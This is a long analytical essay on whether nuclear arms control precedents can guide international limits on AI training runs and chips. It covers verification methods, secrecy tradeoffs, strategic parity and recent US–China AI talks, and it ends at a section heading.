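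Test ban monitoring has the cleanest record. The network detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton. But North Korea announced its tests. A state could hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which under ideal conditions weakens the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so a 5-kiloton explosion would look like one of less than 0.1 kilotons. If the United States is right that China tested secretly in 2020, this would be the network's first serious failure. Baker also mentions a possible secret test in 1979, before the network existed.

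Unfortunately, this is also the record that helps least with AI, because no sensor abroad can detect a training run.

### From nuclear inspections to AI chips

Baker draws a cautiously optimistic conclusion about rules on large-scale training. The argument has three steps:

1. States could require AI chips to have built-in mechanisms that help verify their use, such as a log of activity that nobody can alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had tampered with them.
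2. Nuclear negotiations suggest that governments would object mainly because of secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent.
3. With the right preparations, each of these problems would be no harder than one that some nuclear verification system has already overcome.

In preparation, researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has done without exposing the owner's models or data. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with rules flexible enough to let it expand quickly once they wanted more verification.

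The nuclear evidence for the second preparation is good. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors. They later expanded to all declared nuclear facilities and then, in many countries, to searches for undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles. Legal flexibility also mattered. When the IAEA strengthened its safeguards in the 1990s, changes that needed only a majority vote came years sooner than changes that each country had to ratify.

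Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. Baker also cites New START as an example of inspection that protects secrets, because its inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

Much of chip tracking could also follow nuclear practice. Baker suggests putting instruments on chipmaking machines to count their output, watching factories for undeclared purchases of materials, and checking building plans for hidden rooms. A factory that under-reported its production would have to evade all of these checks.

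Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control never had to verify how software or computer hardware was used, so it offers no obvious model. The first preparation, developing a way to verify this, is therefore a research problem, and nuclear history cannot show that it is solvable. Baker's conclusion is about the difficulties that would remain after researchers solved it.

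The third step also treats the difficulties separately. The IAEA inspects private companies, and INF inspectors visited a rival's missile bases, but no nuclear system did both and also checked what computers were doing. Solving each difficulty under a different treaty is weaker evidence than solving them all under one.

### What Baker and colleagues changed in 2025

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, were much less confident about mechanisms built into chips. They interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security and hardware and concluded that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined government. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Chips may also come from a supplier the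 inspecting side does not trust, and owners usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture.

Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, or 800 times the IAEA's 2022 verification budget. The 2023 study had expressed hope that research could keep the total cost of verification close to that of nuclear safeguards.

They now propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own.

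| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Severe, unsolved security problems |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use and compare it with what the owner declares | Imprecise; could miss small violations |
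| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Hard for other countries to confirm |

If each of the six layers had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, a violation would escape all of them about 1.6 percent of the time. In practice, some layers would probably fail together, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can also coach staff for interviews.

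The last three layers need little new technology, so states could use them soonest. They work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI, for example, credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. But Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink these teams, and there are signs that it may. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its new code by May 2026.

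Baker and colleagues think the technical layers can probably be evaded until research makes substantial progress. Research funding has been small. One family of devices, which combines network taps with tamper-resistant enclosures, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

The 2025 paper also breaks verification into four tasks, which help in comparing training caps with chip limits. Inspectors must confirm that:

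- the computing work a company declares is what it actually did;
- the declared work follows the rules;
- known data centers are not doing undeclared work as well;
- there are no large hidden data centers.

A violator will look for the weakest of these checks, so doing three well does not make up for failing at the other. A training cap could require all four. A ceiling on how many chips a country owns requires only the last, because the rule doesn't depend on how anyone uses the chips. This is a significant advantage of arsenal ceilings as a model, although few published proposals include a ceiling on chips.

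Both studies are about large-scale computing, which the later one defines as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times MIRI's proposed cap. The methods might therefore work for a cap at the frontier of AI but miss many of the runs MIRI wants to stop. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can prevent violations indefinitely, because chips and training methods keep improving. They see it mainly as a way to gain time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses.

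### How long the INF Treaty took

Anthropic is more worried about the time it takes to build a verification system. In June 2026 it said that regimes like the INF Treaty's had taken decades and warned that "we don't have that long."

The INF Treaty took less than a decade. In December 1979, NATO decided to prepare new missiles for Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on November 30, 1981, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* reports that they began to make progress only after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. The two sides signed the treaty on December 8, 1987, just over six years after the talks began and 33 months after Gorbachev took office.

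The INF Treaty entered into force on June 1, 1988, and the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) dates the start of inspections to July 1, less than seven months after the signing. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles and launchers the treaty covered by June 1, 1991. They eliminated almost 2,700 missiles in three years.

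"Decades" is a fairer description of the work that preceded the INF inspections. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on strategic weapons in November 1969, nearly nineteen years before the first INF inspection. They gained experience with satellite monitoring and with settling complaints about compliance, which the INF negotiators could build on. This fits Baker's finding that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one; AI does not yet have a weaker system to build on.

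The INF dates suggest that countries can set up inspections quickly once their leaders want an agreement, but doing so may take longer for AI. INF inspectors relied mostly on simple methods such as counting missiles and measuring their length. An AI agreement might have to wait for network taps and secure chips that nobody has finished developing.

Even the faster INF timetable is slow compared with AI progress. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and that its best model in the spring of 2026 could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours. If that trend continued for 33 months, models would be completing tasks that take a person more than two years of full-time work, and the treaty would apply to very different systems from those that existed when negotiations began.

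The Council on Foreign Relations published a response by Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and international security. Goldstein agrees with Anthropic's warning but thinks the company understates both the dangers of self-improving AI and the barriers to controlling it. Anthropic admits that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that chip designers and manufacturers would have to take part, and that anyone who kept going during a pause could take the lead. But its discussion of managing self-improving AI never mentions China. Goldstein argues that a worldwide pause cannot be achieved without China, and that China is interested in security safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead.

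The INF history gives Goldstein's objection some support. The talks had made little progress in more than three years. In 1985 the Soviet leadership changed, while inspection technology did not. An AI agreement might have to wait for a similar political change in Washington or Beijing, which engineers cannot speed up.

The comparison with silos is slightly off, because many of the missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated traveled on trucks and were much harder to track. The treaty made verification easier by banning these missiles completely, so that finding even one proved a violation. Anthropic's proposed slowdown would presumably leave many training runs legal, and inspectors would have to tell them apart from forbidden ones.

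### Civilian inspections and checks between rivals

Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear policy, objected in September 2026 that writers on AI often "flow freely" between precedents from two quite different kinds of verification. The IAEA looks inside a country to confirm that its civilian nuclear program is really civilian. Arms control verification lets countries check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated. It can be highly intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the test ban's sensors.

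Baker describes IAEA inspections and the exchange of missile base locations separately, but combines them when drawing lessons for AI. Baker uses the cost of the inspections to argue that an AI agreement would be affordable, and the exchange of locations to argue that it would be acceptable.

The distinction matters for an agreement between the United States and China because neither has to accept full IAEA safeguards, which the NPT requires only of countries without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers volunteered to open some of their civilian plants to inspection, partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. China has never taken part in the inspections under INF, START I or New START. The two strongest on-site systems in Baker's comparison have therefore never been applied in full to China, one of the two countries that matter most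 for AI.

Still, the parties to an AI agreement might have good reason to combine the two kinds of verification. Most AI chips are in private data centers, so governments would have to inspect civilian industry, as the IAEA does. If the parties were rivals, each would also want proof that the other government was not helping its companies cheat. To address this problem, Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could be required to report violations on their own territory. A government that repeatedly failed to report them would come under suspicion itself.

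Argentina and Brazil may be the closest nuclear precedent. In 1991 the two former rivals set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear facilities. The IAEA also inspects both countries. This is evidence that rivals can check each other's civilian industries, but neither country had nuclear weapons, and their relations had already improved greatly before the agreement.

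Panda and McKeon call technical work on AI verification sorely needed. But they argue that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI.

### When better monitoring reveals more secrets

Daley explains one way politics and technology could obstruct each other, starting from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even if both would benefit from restraint.

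The fear that inspections will be used for spying is well founded. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. AI data centers fall somewhere between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster of chips may serve ordinary customers, researchers and the military. An inspector checking for a forbidden training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

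Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. The example is an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. The difficulties could feed one another as follows:

1. A government worries about what the monitoring data will reveal, so it restricts the data.
2. The other side is then less sure that it is complying.
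3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the original worry worse.

Better AI tools could speed up this cycle. They would help inspectors find violations, but they would also extract more secrets from the same data. Governments would have to consider what future systems might extract from records that inspectors stored years earlier.

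The third step draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how political actors decide what counts as adequate proof. Opponents of a complete test ban were right that a large cavity could muffle an explosion, but they tended to assume the conditions most favorable to cheating. Supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out and how much a country would lose if caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect.

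The nuclear record does not show that this cycle is inevitable. The Soviet Union rejected inspections under SALT I because it feared spying, but accepted American inspectors at its missile bases sixteen years later. Access grew because the political relationship changed and each side learned from earlier agreements what inspections involved. Baker's advice to start with a limited system relies on this kind of learning. But the 1963 dispute over inspections fits Daley's account better.

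Daley's main remedy is "filterability," which means designing monitoring so that inspectors receive the answer they need and as little else as possible, and so that the inspected side can check what they received. The soft covers on New START missiles are a simple example. They worked because inspectors needed only the number of warheads, which they could count without seeing the design.

Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI. A secure computer could examine a company's models and data and report only whether they comply. One yes-or-no answer a day would add up to 365 bits a year, far too little to leak a model that takes up terabytes. But Daley points out that a series of routine reports could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records.

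Ambiguous test results would be harder to handle. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and then letting the tests release more information. In the most serious cases, they say, inspectors might read the company's code directly, and they admit this would break confidentiality. This process is very close to the cycle Daley describes, although limiting it to suspicious cases should make it less threatening than routine access.

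Daley also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods together before governments harden their positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Test Ban. The group's work shows that technical cooperation can begin before a political agreement, but it took two decades. Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in short cycles and revise its methods often.

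Proving compliance with a chip limit would probably expose fewer secrets than proving compliance with a training cap. Inspectors would need the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers, which reveal a country's computing capacity but not its models or training methods. They would still have to rule out hidden data centers, and ordinary nuclear safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

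## Whether rival states would have the same reasons to agree

Even good inspections help only governments that want an agreement. Daley, who draws heavily on nuclear talks to explain how AI verification could fail, calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." On this view, nuclear history can help with designing inspections, but it doesn't show that the United States and China have the same reasons for restraint that the Cold War superpowers had.

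### The parity argument

By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972, each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and neither could expect to change this by building more missiles. They gave up little by agreeing to a ceiling because it fixed a balance that both could accept. The treaty on missile defenses that they signed the same day protected the balance by allowing each side only two defended sites.

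Mutual vulnerability also made cheating less tempting. A country that secretly deployed 800 warheads above New START's limit of 1,550 would still have faced the other side's 1,550, whereas under a limit of zero it would have faced none.

AI may not have a balance of this kind. AI already speeds up AI research, so a small lead could grow. A government might expect the first country with much more capable systems to gain a lasting advantage. The leading country would then have little reason to accept a limit.

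Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a commentary in Pakistan's Express Tribune, that two countries have agreed to limit strategic weapons only when they were at overall parity or when one decided that it could not win and should settle for an inferior position. Mahmood finds no case in which unequal states limited a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. SALT II, START and New START all set the same limits for both sides.

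SALT I let the Soviet Union keep about 50% more land-based missile launchers than the United States. The United States accepted this because it had more bombers and was fitting more warheads to each missile. Congress still disliked the unequal numbers and asked that future treaties not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. The equal limits that followed were partly a response to American politics.

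The 1963 test ban is a bigger problem for Mahmood's claim. The United States then had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. President Kennedy's defense secretary told the Senate that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority, because it allowed only underground tests, with which the United States had more experience. A leading state may sign a limit because it protects its lead. MIRI's draft could appeal to the United States for the same reason, since each country would keep its existing models and could own any number of chips as long as they were under inspection.

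Some American policymakers want a larger lead before they negotiate. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and reports that these policymakers would extend the lead to as much as two years by closing loopholes in export controls. China might then prefer to accept a poor deal soon, because waiting could leave it with a worse one.

One historical case supports this strategy and another counts against it. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States in 1922, when its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget and it could not hope to outbuild the Americans. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, in 1946 despite the American nuclear monopoly, and tested its own bomb three years later.

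The weaker side's decision probably depends on whether it expects to catch up. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators generally agree that further American restrictions will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. They also think Washington asked for AI talks because it fears China is gaining the advantage. If Chinese leaders believe this too, a longer American lead is more likely to produce a Soviet-style refusal than a Japanese-style concession.

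### How much a lead is worth

The parity argument assumes that one country could gain a large and decisive lead. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, gives several reasons to doubt this. The collection is about artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most economically valuable work.

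Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to reach major AI milestones at nearly the same time. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models had competed well with Western ones despite export controls. They add that neither side would know how large a temporary lead was or how long it would last. This uncertainty should make the leading state more cautious about relying on its advantage.

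In his chapter, James Fearon questions whether even a large lead in AI would be decisive. He argues that AI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or defend perfectly against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could respond with decoys or new ways of delivering its weapons. A country far ahead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the mutual vulnerability behind the Cold War treaties still exists, and an AI agreement would not have to create it.

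Governments act on what they believe, however. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that fear of a disarming attack could lead a country to strike first, even if such an attack is technically impossible. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AI can do militarily. But companies that need investment have strong reasons to exaggerate, and Mueller thinks they are heard more widely than the government.

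Vaynman and Volpe expect rough parity but are pessimistic about arms control for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" where inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement would reveal too much for states to accept, because military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. States accepted IAEA inspections partly because a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces.

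Their chapter is therefore evidence that parity would not be enough to produce an agreement. It is weaker evidence against counting chips, because counting them exposes fewer secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel," in which leading states and companies would set standards that keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or digital watermarks. They cite rocket launch sites as a precedent. Long-range missiles and space rockets used similar sites in the early 1960s, but by the 1970s the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened silos while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither government made the change for arms control. A similar separation in AI could make future limits on weapons easier to verify. It would not stop a company from training a dangerous civilian model,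 which is the main concern behind training caps.

### Category errors and cheating

In a July 2026 article published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg say they think no agreement could solve these problems. They make two logically independent claims, that treating AI as something to count and cap is a "category error" and that China "intends to cheat."

They argue that this is a category error because AI is a general-purpose capability, so countries compete over the industrial inputs to it, such as chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model could draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector counting equipment would see no change. According to a note, Claude 4.7, an AI model, wrote most of that part of the article from a conversation with one of the authors.

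Dodge and Hochberg say the American and Chinese government AI plans of July 2025 both make the error. But they describe the American plan as being about winning a race and the Chinese plan as being about international cooperation and shared technology, and neither sounds much like an arsenal ceiling. The criticism fits MIRI's draft better, but the example of the versatile model does not refute the draft, because a training cap limits how developers make a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

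They also write that nobody can inspect or cap GPU-hours, the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours they run. GPU-hours are close to what a FLOP cap measures, and their own policy depends on some ability to track them, since they want strict export controls on chips, on remote access to chips, and even on chips already sold. Their evidence that current controls leak includes three men charged in Singapore with misrepresenting where AI servers were going, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These cases are evidence against export controls at least as much as against a treaty, under which inspectors could enter Chinese data centers.

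Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing about what countries would give up under a limit. Nuclear warheads have no commercial use, so START I did not make either country poorer. A strict limit on chips would restrict medicine, science and ordinary business as well as dangerous uses. That makes it harder to win support for a treaty, but it doesn't mean that counting chips is based on a misunderstanding of what kind of thing AI is.

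Those who expect China to cheat on a treaty argue that American courts and agencies would enforce it at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone else because it is behind.

They support this with four kinds of evidence:

- Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and the other parties knew but did nothing.
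- The Soviet Union had a poor record of complying with arms control.
- China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations.
- A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to attack about thirty organizations in 2025.

The Versailles case provides little evidence about China's reasons to agree, since the victors imposed that treaty on a defeated country. The case is still a useful warning that detecting a violation achieves nothing if no government will respond.

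The Soviet government apparently cheated on arms treaties most where it was least likely to get caught. It ran an enormous secret biological weapons program in violation of a 1972 convention that had no inspections. It also began building a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the missile defense treaty, but American satellites found it before it was finished. Baker found no known case of a large hidden arsenal under the missile treaties with the strongest inspections. This record supports strong verification as much as it counts against treaties.

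There is less evidence about China itself. Espionage is hostile, but most treaties do not forbid it. Dodge and Hochberg cite no arms control treaty that China has broken, and no Chinese document revealing a plan to break one. A closer precedent is Xi Jinping's 2015 promise to President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer such attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. This is a good reason not to rely on an unverified Chinese commitment, but it falls well short of showing that China would cheat under inspection.

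### Treaties between unequal powers

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best evidence that unequal powers can agree to limit arms. It held Japan to 60 percent of the capital ship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain, and France and Italy to about 33 percent each. The United States, the strongest power, also scrapped most of the unfinished ships in a building program that would probably have given it the world's largest navy.

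In the negotiations for the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships. It accepted 60 percent partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. An AI agreement with unequal limits would need a similar concession, and it isn't obvious what that would be. Distance from its rivals' bases protected Japan, but a country with 60 percent of its rival's computing power gets no advantage from using it at home.

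The gap in AI may also be much wider. Mahmood puts China's production of AI computing capacity at around 4 percent of America's. A treaty that froze this ratio would be far harsher on China than the 60 percent ratio was on Japan, while a treaty that set the ratio at 60 percent would require the United States to stop expanding until China reached that level.

The unequal limits helped to destroy the naval treaty. Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start, and in 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice that it would withdraw. The limits still lasted for more than a decade. That might be long enough for an AI agreement meant to buy time, but not for the indefinite halt that MIRI proposes.

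The NPT is even more unequal and has lasted much longer, but it is a less useful precedent for limits between the United States and China because the countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons were mostly not competing with the countries that kept them. Several of the most capable, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted the bomb so much that they refused to join the treaty.

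The origin of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is more relevant. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China could share a similar interest today. Fearon thinks the main danger from advanced AI is that it could help small groups build biological or chemical weapons, which would threaten both countries regardless of which was ahead in AI. An agreement to reduce that danger might restrict the release of powerful models, but it would let both countries keep racing each other.

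McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, draws a different lesson from the NPT. The treaty helped to create a stigma around acquiring nuclear weapons, and McNamara suggests that a global agreement could do the same for especially dangerous uses of AI. McNamara acknowledges that the comparison is limited because AI is much easier to copy than a bomb, governments would struggle to agree on which of its many dangers to stigmatize, and the NPT took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

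### A shared fear of losing control

Part of the case for an AI treaty holds even if one country is stronger than the other. If advanced AI might escape human control, the country that builds it first could suffer as much as its rival. A simple calculation shows how far the fear of losing control could make up for unequal strength.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points to a country, losing it is worth 0, and a loss of control costs both countries 100. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if nobody loses control. If the chance of losing control is q, the leader's expected score from racing is

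80 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 80 − 180q

The follower's expected score is 20 − 120q, which is at most 20. An agreement removes the risk and divides 100 points between the two countries.

| Points under the agreement (leader, follower) | Risk above which the leader prefers to agree |
|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 17 percent |
| 65, 35 | 8 percent |
| 80, 20 | Any risk at all |

The scores are invented, but the pattern is general. The leading state needs to be quite worried before it accepts an equal deal, and much less worried if the deal preserves part of its lead. If each state had a 50 percent chance of winning, any risk would justify an equal deal. Parity therefore makes an agreement easier, but a leading state can still accept an equal deal if it is worried enough.

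The calculation leaves out cheating and assumes that both governments see the same risk and the same odds. A follower that expects to overtake the leader would reject the unequal deals. China has rejected unequal nuclear ceilings and might also refuse an AI limit that made its present disadvantage permanent.

McNamara thinks that every power has a basic interest in not endangering humanity's future, and suggests a Cold War method for acting on it. Under "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction," one country makes a voluntary concession and keeps encouraging its rivals to respond. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to begin, because it cares less about military advantage and is already behind in AI. But because it is behind, the leaders would lose little by ignoring its concession. The Soviet Union had more to offer when it unilaterally stopped nuclear testing in August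 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about eighteen months.

### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI, but their published statements mention no limits on training runs or chips. The accord in the title of Mahmood's commentary is a separate White House arrangement, and Mahmood says it is not legally binding.

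In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." In nuclear theory, strategic stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, so the phrase could suggest that both countries accept mutual vulnerability. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* interprets the phrase as being as much about politics and economics as about the military balance.

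Xi's visit to Washington in September had more specific results. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on military crisis communications, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

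Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US and Chinese leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Xinhua announcement calls it artificial intelligence. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident.

American officials have ruled out anything larger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance," as Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the parity argument is right, a leading state would reason this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive in November, saying he expected the two countries to share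 methods for testing advanced models.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

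BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a firmer result than the Chinese account of the meeting, which does not mention guardrails. BigGo Finance also notes that the United States had tightened controls on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The most concrete commitment concerns weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, according to the American government, both leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but that neither side has explained how this would work. Xi had accepted a narrower version in 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

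Xi's public statements are consistent with a shared fear of losing control, as is Mahmood's report that China's top intelligence official called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. But China gives up nothing by calling for human control, and a country that is behind has reason to favor caution, as Dodge and Hochberg point out. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centers would be stronger evidence that China shares this fear, but neither government appears to have proposed such inspections.

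The new incident channel most resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons at the time, but the hotline did not require either side to give up any. SALT I came nearly nine years later, after the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles.

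## Whether the precedents are chosen selectively

Most of the agreements that AI proposals take as models were successes, including the 1963 hotline and SALT I. Arms control also includes plans that states rejected, treaties that never took effect and agreements with no checks on compliance. Citing only the successes can make a new agreement look more likely than it is. Most published critics of nuclear comparisons instead object that AI is too unlike a bomb for nuclear history to be much help.

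### What the critics object to

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accept that the two technologies have one useful thing in common. Each needs scarce physical inputs, which are enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a large AI model. They then give three reasons why AI is harder to control:

- A country can run a nuclear power plant without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so those steps are a warning sign. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.
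- Moving reactors or centrifuges across a border attracts attention, while anyone can copy a model's files. Users can also strip out its safeguards cheaply by training it a little further.
- Governments do not control the industry. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

These are mainly objections to nonproliferation as a model, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology. They are weaker against a training cap, which doesn't require separating peaceful models from harmful ones. Klyman and Piliero, whose doubts are about what happens once a model exists, agree that governments can control computing power and use it to limit who builds the most advanced models.

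The advantages of extra warheads leveled off, which helped make SALT I acceptable. The paper's comparison chart says that AI's advantages do not plateau, but the paper does not develop the point. This difference is a bigger problem for using arsenal ceilings as a precedent.

Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about conduct as precedents. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous maneuvers and to give notice of some hazardous activities. The agreement did not limit the ships, so new naval technology did not make it obsolete. They suggest a similar rule requiring notice of large training runs. Such a rule would be easier to accept than a cap, but it would not stop any run. A FLOP threshold for giving notice would also go out of date as quickly as one for a ban.

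In "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy" (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche argue, in a passage that Gibbons quotes, that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. This objection is more serious for ceilings than for test bans, because a ceiling depends on counting what each side holds and nobody can count the copies of a public model. Test bans serve as a precedent for training caps, which apply before there is anything to release.

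In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The American record partly supports putting domestic governance first. Congress put atomic energy under government control in 1946, seventeen years before the first test ban. But the law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies came a year after the United States joined, so a treaty can also lead to domestic rules.

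Panda still finds nuclear precedents useful in some areas. The newsletter he wrote with McKeon to accompany the Foreign Affairs essay calls the analogy "troubled" but includes verification among those areas, and it mentions limits on both weapons and tests. So the critics who come closest to discussing test bans and ceilings recommend learning from them. They also advise against designing verification around the worst case. MIRI's limit of 16 chips could be criticized on this ground, though MIRI would reply that the worst case here is human extinction.

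*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford research center on international security, argues that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear comparisons are steering American policy off course. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." People who want to race can cite the years before 1945, while people who want limits cite the years after 1962. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is also the aim of many treaty proposals.

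Gibbons does find the comparison helpful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Both arrangements give one person too much responsibility, although the harm from a model comes later and through other people's use of it. This argument is about who controls a dangerous technology, not whether states can limit tests or stockpiles. Control also differs in practice, because the leaders who signed START I could order their own forces to destroy missiles, while a president who signed an AI treaty would need legal power over companies.

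### The wider record of arms control

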